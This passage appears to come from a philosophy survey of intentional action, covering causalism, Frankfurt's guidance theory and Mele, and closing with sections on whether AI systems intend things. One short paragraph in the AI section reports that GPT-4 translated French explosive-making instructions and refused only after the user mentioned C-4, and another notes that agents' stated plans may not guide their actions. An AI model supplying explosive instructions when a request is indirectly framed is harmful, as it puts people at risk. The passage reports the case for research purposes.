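| All five skilled actions | 5.06 | 2.38 | 2.20 |
| Suzy locks the door | 5.20 | 3.10 | 2.92 |
| All five habitual actions | 4.88 | 3.32 | 3.05 |

The average rating for "intentionally" was significantly above the midpoint of 4 in every story except one about mini-golf. Vekony and colleagues were surprised that quite a few people in the second study gave ratings of 4 or more for knowledge or awareness, and wondered whether these people had believed the stories. Among the 133 people who denied both, the average rating for "intentionally" was 4.38, still significantly above the midpoint.

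A defender of Anscombe has a good answer to the first study. Andy loses sight of the ball only after it has left his hands. Until then, he is taking a shot and knows that he is. In another of the stories, a bottle knocks a hockey player unconscious just as he hits the puck, so he isn't doing anything as the puck slides towards the target. Paul notes that Anscombe's followers claim only that people know what they are in the middle of doing. They accept that people usually need to look to know whether they have succeeded.

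Suzy is a harder case, because in the story she is completely unaware of what she is doing while she turns the key, and most participants seem to have accepted this. That counts against saying that she knows it without paying attention, although she would probably have said "locking the door" at once if asked what she was doing. Vekony and colleagues do not think that majority opinion settles the question, but they think defenders of the knowledge condition need to explain it.

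Many philosophers sympathetic to Anscombe now defend a weaker claim. Davidson himself held that people must know what they are doing under at least one description, and the copier knows that he is writing. Others say that agents must believe they are doing what they intentionally do, or that they normally know they are doing it. The copier is still a counterexample to the belief condition, because he has no confident belief that he is making ten copies. The claim about what agents normally know is much safer, but it can't be used to define intentional action.

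### Can we divide an action into a movement and a cause?

Thompson, Douglas Lavin and Anton Ford also object to causalism on grounds that don't depend on agents always knowing what they are doing. They deny that an action is a movement plus a further ingredient, and so are among the philosophers who reject Wittgenstein's question about raising an arm. On their view, asking what to add to a movement to get an action is like asking what to add to chalk marks to get a sentence.

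Like Fritts, Thompson starts from explanations that mention a larger activity, such as "I'm cracking eggs because I'm making an omelette". Speaks (2009) discusses Thompson's claim that these "naive" explanations are more fundamental than explanations that mention desires in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*. On this view, someone who says "because I want to make an omelette" is also describing making the omelette as a project, but one at an earlier stage.

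The parts of making an omelette, such as melting the butter and cracking the eggs, are also intentional actions. Thompson thinks these parts can be divided into further intentional actions indefinitely. Even someone raising an arm first raises it a few inches, in order to raise it higher. If so, there are no basic actions, and we never reach a mere movement that a mental state could have set off. Lavin argues that causal theories need basic actions, because in a basic action the mental state is supposed to cause the movement directly.

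This argument has two weaknesses. First, someone who raises an arm in a single swing may not intentionally raise it the first few inches. Santiago Amaya similarly denied that Alice intentionally takes each step while mowing. Second, even if every part of an action is an action, its causes might still make it an action. Every patch of a sunburn is sunburned, and it is a sunburn because the sun caused it. The comparison with writing isn't decisive either. If rain left streaks that looked like a sentence on a dusty blackboard, nobody would have written anything, partly because of how the marks got there.

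Thompson also doubts that there is a sharp break between intending and acting. Someone decides to make an omelette, checks for eggs, buys milk and starts cooking, and we could treat these as stages of one process. An intention would then be part of the action and could not cause the whole of it. But an early stage of a process can still cause later ones. It is also hard to find any process in Davidson's example of a man who intends to trap a tiger but has not yet done anything about it.

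### Al's reason, and the talking leaves

Anscombe's followers can answer Davidson's challenge by saying that Al's reason for mowing depends on how he understands what he is doing. If he is mowing to get back at his neighbour, he knows that he is, and revenge is part of the order of means and ends he would describe if we asked him why. Unlike Sehon's method, this answer doesn't favour the more sensible of his two reasons.

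People can misunderstand themselves, like Davidson's poisoner, who sincerely cites the kinder of her two motives, so an Anscombean needs a way to tell an agent's practical understanding from the story they tell about themselves. Schwenkler's account suggests one, since he thinks practical thought makes people ready to correct what they are doing. If Al is mowing for revenge and learns that his neighbour is away, he will probably wait until the neighbour comes back. But then Al's understanding affects when he mows, and a causalist will say that it is one of the causes of his mowing.

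Anscombe discussed Wittgenstein's remark about leaves that say "Now I'll go this way" and "Now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them about. She thought that if the leaves would have moved the same way without these thoughts, they were a bad model of people who express their intentions. Schwenkler infers that practical knowledge must not only be a formal cause but also affect how the agent's body moves. The chapter *Practical Knowledge* argues that Anscombe meant it to be both a formal and an efficient cause, although other interpreters disagree.

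If that reading is right, Anscombe's account is compatible with the claim that people's thoughts help to cause their actions. Paul notes that Velleman and Kieran Setiya treat intentions both as belief-like states that amount to knowledge when all goes well and as efficient causes of what people do. Thompson's followers would object that this view again divides an action into a mental state and a movement.

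Paul goes further toward causalism and holds that people infer what they are doing from their intentions, usually without noticing. The man at the pump knows what he intends, and people generally do what they intend, so he can tell that he is pumping without watching his arm. On this account, his knowledge depends on his intention reliably causing his action, and it does not make the action intentional. Critics reply that he would then know about his own pumping much as an onlooker could, by inferring it from evidence.

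## Must an intentional action have a particular causal history?

Most causalists think that the man at the pump is poisoning the household intentionally because of what caused his arm to move. But people who say that an action needs the right causal history may mean any of three things:

1. Certain mental states of the agent must set the movement off.
2. Those mental states must go on controlling the movement while it happens.
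3. The agent must have acquired those mental states in a certain way, or must have had a certain kind of past.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A causalist who insists on continuing control can hold that it doesn't matter what the agent was doing last year, or whether the agent existed then. Harry Frankfurt thought that control was the mark of action but denied that an action must have any particular antecedents.

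### Frankfurt's argument

In *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978), Frankfurt accepts that actions are as likely to have causes as other events are, but denies that having a particular kind of cause is part of what makes them actions. He argues that any kind of antecedent a causalist chooses could also produce a mere bodily movement. Suppose two climbers both intend to drop their partners. One opens his hand, while the other is so unnerved by his intention that he loses his grip. Since both had the same kind of intention but only the first acted, Frankfurt looks for the difference in what is happening while the hand opens.

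Strictly speaking, the climbers have different causal histories, because only one includes an attack of nerves. A causalist can say that the difference lies in how the intention leads to the movement. Frankfurt's argument therefore works best against theories that define intentional action only by its initial cause.

Frankfurt also argues from timing. He thinks that while people are acting, they are in touch with their movements in a way they are not when their bodies merely move. A theory that mentions only earlier causes allows someone to lose this connection just as the action begins. Aguilar (2020) explains in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* that Frankfurt thinks such a theory also gives a strange account of self-knowledge. People would have to infer that they are raising an arm from how the movement came about, and could not know it from their awareness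 of what is happening now.

The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* suggest answering the argument from timing by noting that an intention can have a continuing role, as it does for someone swimming the Channel. The argument is a good objection to the view that mental states only have to start a movement, but a causalist who requires continuing control can accept it.

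Frankfurt holds that a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance. He calls behaviour purposive if something would correct it when it went off course. Purposive behaviour is not always action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, but a mechanism in the body controls them, not the person. Aguilar mentions another example, anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand seems to guide complex movements that the patient does not regard as their own. So Frankfurt has to explain both what guidance is and when it belongs to the person.

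Frankfurt thinks an explanation of the difference between actions and mere happenings must also apply to spiders, which can be active or passive with respect to the movements of their legs. According to *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, he concludes that the explanation cannot appeal to "distinctive higher faculties". This is a problem for Davidson, who counts an event as an action only if it is intentional under some description. It is less of a problem for someone who wants to explain only *intentional* action, since a spider might act without intending anything.

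### Coasting downhill

The climber who opens his hand actively controls it, but Frankfurt thinks people can guide a movement without intervening in it. In his best-known example, a car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so never touches the brake or turns the wheel. Frankfurt says the driver is still guiding the car, because the driver is prepared and able to intervene if necessary.

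If this is right, the driver can be doing something even though gravity, not a mental state, is moving the car. Di Nucci, who wants to replace causalism with a theory of this kind, thinks passive guidance also avoids circularity, because if guiding a movement were always an action, we would be explaining action in terms of action.

Mele's reply, *Passive Action* (1997), begins with an example. As part of a fraternity initiation, some students put Peter on a sled while he is asleep and push him down a snowy hill. He wakes up on the way down. He could steer or roll off, but he decides to lie still and pretend to be asleep, so that the students will think the prank hasn't bothered him. There is no log ahead, but he would take control if he saw one.

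Peter's ride started with a push, not with any mental state of his. If he still comes to be riding down the hill intentionally, then an intentional action can continue a movement that the agent's mental states did not start. A causalist can allow for this by saying that Peter's decision helps sustain the rest of the ride.

Mele says the same about the driver. To be satisfied with how the car is moving, the driver must want or intend something about its movement, such as to save petrol by letting it roll. In a normal case, a driver who did not want to coast would not be coasting. But if the brakes, accelerator and steering have all failed without the driver noticing, the car is merely carrying the driver along, and the driver is not coasting intentionally.

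Mele also argues that being prepared and able to intervene is not what makes coasting intentional. He gives two further versions of the story:

- A demon is reading the driver's mind and would paralyse the driver at the first sign of a decision to brake. The driver never decides to brake, so the demon does nothing. Mele thinks the driver coasts intentionally despite being unable to intervene.
- A reckless driver decides to keep coasting whatever happens. This driver is not prepared to intervene, but Mele thinks the coasting is still intentional.

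The reckless driver is easier for Frankfurt to deal with than the demon case. The driver could still brake after a change of mind, and Frankfurt might say that this is enough for guidance, but the demon takes away even that ability.

In another version, the driver decides to coast and becomes paralysed halfway down. The decision helps cause the whole descent, but only the part before the paralysis is intentional. Mele infers that an intention must keep sustaining an action, as a golfer's intention sustains her swing. She will stop if she decides during the backswing that she has picked the wrong club. The driver's case is good evidence that the right mental states can start a process without making all of it intentional.

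### Does the intention sustain the coasting?

It is harder to say how the driver's intention sustains the coasting, since it doesn't push the car. Mele considers a driver who, if they had not decided to coast, would have been indifferent to the car's motion and done nothing about it, so the car would have rolled on in the same way. He compares this to a case where one person dials a number that someone else would otherwise have dialled at the same moment. The first caller still made the phone ring. The comparison is imperfect, because the driver doesn't act on the car as the caller acts on the phone.

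Some philosophers think a movement is an action if the person intends it to continue and could stop it, even if the intention has no effect. Mele argues against them with the example of his own breathing. As he sits thinking, he notices his breathing and intends it to go on. He could hold his breath, but he denies that his ordinary breathing thereby becomes an action of his, because the intention does not affect it.

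This seems right, but the driver's situation is very similar. Gravity keeps the car moving much as the body's own mechanisms keep Mele breathing, and in each case the person would interfere if they changed their mind. If the driver's intention sustains the coasting, it is not obvious why Mele's does not sustain his breathing.

We could avoid the difficulty by saying that people in such cases intentionally *let* something continue. The driver intentionally leaves the brake alone, and Mele could intentionally let himself go on breathing. In both cases, the intention only has to explain why the person does not interfere, and need not move anything. But then Mele's reply to Frankfurt depends on whether intentions can cause people *not* to do things.

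### Di Nucci's answer

Di Nucci objects that Mele has shown only that we can attribute to the driver an intention to coast, not that we must. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home. Coasting does not interfere with this, so the driver lets the car roll. If a tree were blocking the road, the intention to get home would be enough to explain why the driver braked. The driver has no intention *not* to coast, but that is different from intending to coast.

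This would refute a causalist who accepted the Simple View, that people intend whatever they do intentionally, but Mele rejects that view. In a note to *Passive Action*, he says that every overt intentional action requires some relevant intention, though not necessarily an intention to perform that action. The driver's intention to get home can explain the coasting, just as Alice's intention to mow the lawn can explain her next step.

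Di Nucci anticipates this reply and says that a general intention to get home is not enough for a causalist, because on Davidson's account the driver's desire or belief would have to be about coasting. This is a fair point about Davidson's 1963 theory, but Mele doesn't hold that theory. Even Davidson could say the driver believes that letting the car roll is a way of getting home.

Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's discussion of a bystander who fails to save a drowning child. Sartorio argues that he fails to jump in because he does not form an intention to jump in, not because he forms an intention *not* to. If coasting is a failure to brake, we might similarly explain it by the driver's lack of an intention to brake. None of the driver's intentions would then be a cause of it.

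But a daydreaming driver also has no intention to brake and could easily form one, and a daydreamer who has not noticed that the car is rolling is not coasting intentionally. The difference seems to be that Frankfurt's driver knows what the car is doing and is content with it, and these are states of mind. Di Nucci could accept this and still deny that these states cause the coasting. He cites Zhu, another critic of Mele, who points out that an intention may be necessary without being a cause. This brings back Davidson's challenge to explain what makes saving petrol, rather than enjoying the silence, the driver's reason for coasting when it could be either.

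Neither of these replies deals with Mele's demon, and Frankfurt cannot easily reject that example because he had used a similar one himself. In 1969 he described someone who decides and acts without interference, although an observer would have stepped in at any sign of a different decision. Frankfurt held that this person is responsible for the action despite having no alternative. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt versus Frankfurt*, argues that this example is incompatible with Frankfurt's account of guidance. If acting requires being able to intervene in what one is doing, the person in the example is not guiding their behaviour and so is not acting. Someone who prefers the account of guidance can give up the 1969 example and say that Mele's driver is not acting either. But that is hard to believe, since the demon does nothing and everything else is as it would be on an ordinary drive.

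*The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) also criticizes recent versions of the guidance theory, but does not side with causalism. It recommends drawing on Anscombe to develop a different claim of Frankfurt's, that actions and mere movements differ in themselves.

### Movements that another person produces

An intention may keep controlling a movement through someone else, as when the Martians carry out Norm's intention to climb a ladder. In Peacocke's 1979 example, a neurophysiologist reads intentions from a patient's brain and stimulates the nerves so that the patient's body moves exactly as intended. Peacocke thinks the patient is not acting, so he rules out causal chains that run through another person's intentions.

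Peacocke's rule excludes too much. In an example of John Bishop's, the nerves to a patient's muscles have been cut, and an assistant intentionally holds together the wires that connect them. The causal chain runs through someone else's intentional action, but the patient still seems to be moving their own arm. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls such helpers "prosthetic agents" and objects that the rule is arbitrary unless we can say what is wrong with the case it was meant to exclude but not with this one.

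Bishop thinks the two cases differ in their feedback. People usually regulate a movement using information about how it is going. When the assistant holds the wires, this information still reaches the patient's brain, but Bishop thinks that in Peacocke's case it goes to the neurophysiologist. He therefore requires that if a movement involves feedback, the feedback return to the agent whose intention started the movement.

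*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues in reply that the neurophysiologist could pass the information back to the patient. The patient would then meet Bishop's condition, although the neurophysiologist would still be producing the movements. The paper also describes a patient who tries to control a movement by watching fake images in an arrangement of mirrors. The patient's brain receives feedback, but not from the patient's body, and the movement matches the intention only by accident. Bishop could also require that the feedback come from the movement itself, which would exclude the mirror case but not the case of the neurophysiologist who passes on accurate information.

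Bishop also says, perhaps more helpfully, that it is up to the neurophysiologist how the patient's body moves, even if the neurophysiologist has a policy of following the patient's intentions. The assistant can stop the patient's arm from moving by letting go of the wires, but cannot control how it moves. This explains the difference without excluding every chain that passes through a second person. It also fits the case of Jane's artificial finger, since the computer that moves it makes no decisions of its own.

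### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, applies this idea to a well-known argument about free will. Derk Pereboom describes Professor Plum, who kills Ms. White for selfish reasons, in four versions:

1. Just before Plum starts deliberating, neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason more selfishly. They know that this guarantees he will decide to kill White, which he would not have done otherwise.
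2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not interfere afterwards.
3. Plum's home and community trained him to reason in this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not morally responsible in the version with the button, and that no difference between one version and the next matters enough to make him responsible in the others. He concludes that nobody is responsible for an action that earlier events determined.

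Pereboom assumes that Plum at least decides and acts in every version. Buckareff denies this of the version in which the neuroscientists press the button. He thinks Plum begins by intending to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists then guide the process to the result they want. The causal chain leading to the decision passes through their intentions, just as the chain leading to the patient's movement passes through the neurophysiologist's. Buckareff concludes that this Plum doesn't intentionally decide to kill White. The ordinary Plum does, because nobody else is guiding his deliberation, so the versions differ in a way that matters.

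One objection is that Plum intends only to make up his mind, whereas the neuroscientists intend him to choose murder. Buckareff answers that the two intentions need not match. Suppose Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist with no particular charity in mind makes sure that she gives to some famine charity. Buckareff thinks the interference still deprives Maria of agency.

Buckareff allows that Plum could decide for himself with the help of a device that replaced damaged tissue in his brain. The device would have no aims of its own and would function as part of him. Neuroscientists who had promised always to help Plum reach his goals would be like the device, but those in Pereboom's story are pursuing their own.

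The comparison with Peacocke's patient is weaker than Buckareff suggests. The patient's intention does not move the patient's body in the normal way, because the neurophysiologist has taken over that job. Pereboom's neuroscientists make Plum more selfish but do not interfere with his reasoning after that. Their intervention is more like slipping someone a drug that makes them callous. We might well excuse someone drugged this way, but we would not usually say that they had decided nothing.

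Pereboom compares the button to ordinary influences, such as people becoming less generous after hearing that their team has lost. Buckareff replies that nobody is using the football result to guarantee a particular decision. That is true, but his reply makes whether Plum decides depend on whether somebody planned the outcome. Pereboom also imagines a machine that came into existence by chance and affects Plum in exactly the same way. Buckareff says that a device can undermine agency by carrying out its designer's intentions, but this machine has no designer. If Plum would decide to kill White under this machine's influence, it is odd to say that he would not decide to when the neuroscientists have the same effect on his brain.

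Even if Buckareff is right about the decision, Plum may still kill White intentionally. People acquire many intentions without deciding anything, as Mele does when he unlocks his office in the morning. Once Plum intends to kill White, his own intention, rather than the neuroscientists, starts and guides what he does, and Mele's account requires nothing more. Buckareff says little about the versions in which other people programmed or trained Plum in advance, but he suggests that Plum lacks at most free agency in them, not intentional agency.

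### An adult with no past

Plum's programmers shaped him long before he acted. We can test whether an intentional action requires any remote past by imagining an adult who has none. In 1987 Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes the tree. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of it. The copy, which he calls Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends.

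Davidson denies that Swampman has any thoughts. In his view, a person's words and thoughts are about houses or friends partly because of the person's past dealings with them, and Swampman has had no such dealings. If Swampman has no thoughts, he has no intentions and does nothing intentionally. Remote history would then matter to intentional action, but because of a theory of what gives thoughts their content, not a theory of action. Someone who thinks that a person's present physical state is enough for thought can reject Davidson's conclusion without changing the causal theory.

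Suppose, then, that Swampman does have beliefs and intentions. He wants to get indoors, believes that turning the handle will open the door, and intends to turn it. The intention starts his hand moving and guides it until the door opens. Many of his beliefs are false, including his apparent memories of breakfast, but people with false beliefs often act intentionally. On Mele's account, being settled on a plan does not depend on how one became settled on it. There seems to be no reason to deny that Swampman opens the door intentionally.

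The constitutive claim, that actions are intentional because of what caused them, is compatible with this. If Swampman had come into existence with red, sore skin, he would not have had a sunburn, because the sun would not have caused the redness. But he could get a sunburn that afternoon. Likewise, his movements can have the right causes as soon as he has intentions that can cause them.

Whether Swampman would be morally responsible for what he did is a separate question, and Mele thinks a person's past can matter to it. *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two equally talented philosophers. One works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. The other cares more about other things until her dean has her brainwashed overnight, without her knowledge, to give her the same values as her colleague. The next day both work for the same reasons, and each does so intentionally.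 Mele thinks only the first is autonomous in living this way, because the brainwashing bypassed the second woman's capacity to control her mental life.

Mele uses cases like this to argue that people may not be responsible for acting on values that others have implanted in them and that they cannot shed. A compatibilist, who thinks that people can be responsible even if earlier events determined what they did, can accept this. But some compatibilists prefer what Michael McKenna calls a hard-line reply, which is that a manipulated person who reasons and acts as a responsible person does is responsible too. They and Mele can agree about which of the two philosophers works intentionally, so the cases give neither side a reason to change its account of intentional action.

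Mele's condition rules out a certain kind of past, but it does not require people to have a past. The dean overrode values the second philosopher already had, along with her ability to assess new ones. Nobody did this to Swampman, who had no values or abilities before the lightning struck. He could therefore meet the condition on his first day, although we might still hesitate to blame him for acting on a character he had no chance to examine or change.

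## Can AI systems have intentions and act intentionally?

Computer scientists have been writing programs with "intentions" since the 1980s. Bratman helped start the practice by co-authoring a 1988 paper that turned his theory of planning into a software design. These programs keep separate records of their beliefs, desires and intentions, so computer scientists call them belief-desire-intention (BDI) software.

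In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) use air traffic control to explain why a program needs to store intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Suppose a program has worked out the order in which planes should land, and then the wind changes. A program that followed decision theory would work out the best order again after every change, which would take time it could use to direct the planes. An ordinary program would keep to its first answer even if the wind had made that answer useless. Rao and Georgeff's compromise is to store the chosen course of action and reconsider it only when something significant happens. This stored course of action is the program's intention.

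### How long must a commitment last?

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built intentions out of beliefs and goals. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out their central definition. Put in words, an agent has a persistent goal if:

1. it has chosen that something will be true later;
2. it believes that this is not true yet;
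3. it will not drop the choice until it believes either that the thing is true or that it never will be.

To intend an action is then to have the persistent goal of having done it right after believing that one was about to do it.

Cohen and Levesque's definition requires more than settledness. On Mele's view, Ed intended to return the insult even if he changed his mind an hour later. But if he changed his mind without believing that he had returned it or that he never could, then by Cohen and Levesque's definition he never had a persistent goal, and so never intended to return it. Cohen and Levesque also describe a weaker commitment, which an agent can drop for other reasons, but *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that they do not analyse those reasons.

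In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff instead treat intention as a basic state that does not reduce to belief and desire. This lets them describe agents that differ in how readily they give up commitments. A blindly committed agent refuses any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent gives up a commitment when its beliefs change, and an open-minded agent, such as Ed, does so when its beliefs or its desires change. On Mele's view, all three kinds of agent could be equally settled while their intentions last.

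Munindar Singh noticed that Cohen and Levesque's definition also prevents agents from intentionally doing the same thing twice in a row. Agents who believe they have just done something cannot have the goal of making it true that they have just done it. Creel and colleagues reply that each action should aim at its own result, as a lumberjack means each chop to cut deeper than the last. They conclude that agents should never intend an action for its own sake. This accounts for the lumberjack's repeated chops, but it rules out intentionally doodling for no further purpose.

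A stored intention in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program does most of what Mele and Bratman expect an intention to do. Once the program has stored a plan, it stops choosing between options, works out the means and acts when the time comes. The stored plan also causes the program's actions, because the software reads it and carries it out. If being settled is just being in a state that does these things, the program is settled. It is doubtful, though, whether the plan has content of its own, since a line of data may be about landing a plane only because engineers read it that way.

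Some researchers doubt that intelligent agents need a stored commitment. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and adjusts its behaviour according to the results, to challenge Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and turns a person's reasoning from ends to means. But people do seem to commit themselves. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had people steer towards either of two equally desirable destinations in a simple computer game. Over four experiments, people showed three signs of commitment, including persistent pursuit of a goal, that did not appear in an agent driven purely by desires. A reinforcement learner may therefore manage without intentions but lack the commitment that people show and that interests Mele.

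### A definition that applies to learned systems

Programmers do not give most present AI systems a separate record of intentions. The systems learn from examples or rewards, and any intentions they have must have developed during training. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that can be applied to such systems. Its simplest version is roughly:

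> An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to him, losing the garage costs him 4, and he does not care about the car.

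| | Value of burning | Value of not burning |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| If he gets the money either way | 6 | 10 |
| If the car is destroyed either way | 6 | 0 |

Bob burns the garage because doing so has a payoff of 6 for him, while leaving it alone has a payoff of 0. He intends to get the money, because he would do better to leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still do better to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

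The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these benefits would be enough by itself. The definition picks out the smallest set of outcomes that would remove her reason to give if they were guaranteed anyway. This set contains all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

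Ward and colleagues define intending an outcome, which they distinguish from acting intentionally and from intending to do something in the future. Their definition does not capture being settled on a plan. For example, a driver takes Route 101 to San Francisco although Route 280 is equally good. If we compare the two roads, Route 280 is already as good without any guaranteed outcome, so the smallest set of outcomes is empty and the driver intends nothing. If we compare taking Route 101 with staying at home, the driver intends to reach San Francisco. We cannot tell from either comparison that the driver is settled on Route 101.

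*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner 2018), which Ward and colleagues build on, also defines intending an action. The agent must perform the action, have had an alternative, and not have expected any alternative to be better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this definition to Davidson's climber, whose nerves make him let go of the rope. They argue that he had no alternative by then, so he did not intend to let go. The verdict is right, but the definition does not explain it, because whoever builds the model has to decide that the climber's nerves left him without options, which is very close to deciding that he had lost control.

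### Testing for intentions

Ward and colleagues also turn their definition into a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system then acts differently. In one study, a system learned to play a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the system still headed for the far right, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another system, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

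Similar tests were run on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When told to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user had mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised that the instructions were for an explosive until the user named it. Or naming the explosive may have led GPT-4 to put avoiding harm before being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee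 that the user would know how to make the explosive.

The test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat would leave the boiler off if the room were certain to stay at 20 degrees anyway, so by this test it seems to intend to keep the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their test may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and they think the test is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

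### Is useful prediction enough?

Some philosophers would not object to attributing intentions so widely. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could meet this condition, and that it does not require consciousness or intelligence. An interpretationist can still deny that the thermostat has intentions by saying that its wiring explains its behaviour just as well.

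*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly argues that if we find it useful, and perhaps indispensable, to explain what an AI system does by treating it as an agent, this is at least good evidence that it is one. The paper also considers the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or to differently worded questions. If a model recommends a plan to one user and rejects it for another, there may be no stable intention that explains both answers.

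Realists think successful explanation is not enough, and that a system intends something only if it has internal states that represent what it is to do and help cause its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models at least have internal representations. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from the model's internal activity alone whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal states changed its output, so these states help cause its behaviour.

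However, a representation of a board is more like a belief than an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein think a system with beliefs and desires must also have robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. The way language models play games suggests that they may have complex plans, but their output may not be stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it.

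Mele's theory fits realism more easily than interpretationism. An interpretationist could attribute to a model the intention to win a game because this explains its moves well, and leave open what produces the moves. For a causalist, the moves are intentional only if the intention also helps to produce them. Davidson, whom many philosophers read as an interpretationist, accepted both views, so they are compatible, but a causalist still has to look for what causes the moves.

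### Do a model's stated plans guide it?

Agents built on language models often write out a plan before they start a task. The plan can look like a statement of the agent's intention even if it has no effect on what the agent does. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites research by Barez and colleagues suggesting that such plans can be plausible justifications that do not determine the agent's actions.

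Giving a model different reasoning and seeing whether it acts differently can show whether its reasoning affects its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with agents that moved around simple grids described in text. They took the opening of the reasoning that led to one decision and inserted it before another. When they forced the model to act, it followed the transplanted reasoning, so what a model writes can be a cause of what it does. Editing the model's internal activity while it reasoned gave them only limited control over its actions, though they may not have edited the right part.

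Okcu and colleagues also found that models often represented relevant information more reliably than their behaviour reflected it. Behaviour alone can therefore be misleading, since a model that moves the wrong way may seem to lack information about its goal's location when it has that information but fails to use it.

Guidance requires more than a cause, because the agent must also keep to the plan and correct mistakes. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) notes that language-model agents may depart from their plans. In the method it tests, a model declares one of four kinds of plan, such as a fixed sequence or a search through options, and software designed for that kind of plan carries it out. Compared with a standard method in which the model plans and then acts step by step, success rose from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text,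 and from 36 to 44 percent on a test of repairing real software.

The large improvement on household tasks suggests that the models had not been guiding themselves well, although the added software may have helped in other ways. The added software also makes it less clear what has the intention. If the model writes the plan and a separate program keeps the work on course, the best candidate is the combined system, which is rather like the older BDI software.

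Researchers can also look for a plan's influence by replaying the same actions with and without the plan in the agent's record and comparing the model's internal activity, as *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) describes. The paper points out that a difference would not show that the plan's content mattered, because the two records also differ in length and layout. Researchers would need to compare the plan with a scrambled version and with filler text of the same length. To test for guidance in Mele's sense, they could also disrupt the agent halfway through and see whether it returned to the plan.

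### Is there an agent at all?

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct examples, are not. Both kinds of system learn to produce suitable outputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for, and it produces systems that use the effects of one output to do better later. Language models first learn to predict text and then usually receive further training, some of it with rewards. On Butlin's view, rewarding a model for single replies would do little to make it an agent, but rewarding it for completing long tasks might do much more.

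*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that an agent is anything, natural or artificial, that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A chess program that searches ahead seems to qualify. It makes a move because of the consequences it calculates, which is at least similar to acting for a reason.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models are agents of the kind that moral responsibility requires. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and software then picks one, often partly at random. Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice, that a model does not own its outputs as commitments, and that reasons do not guide them. The point about randomness is right. Keshet also argues that a mapping from inputs to probable outputs fully describes how a model works, but this does not show that reasons play no role,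 just as a complete description of someone's brain chemistry would not show that reasons play no role in what that person does. Moral responsibility may also require more than intention does, since an agent can be settled in Mele's thin sense without owning a commitment.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore 2025) argues that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within the rigid limits of objectives people have programmed into them. However, nobody programmed the video-game system to ignore the coin and head for the far right. Where a goal came from may not matter anyway, since Mele thinks the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed into caring about hard work still works intentionally.

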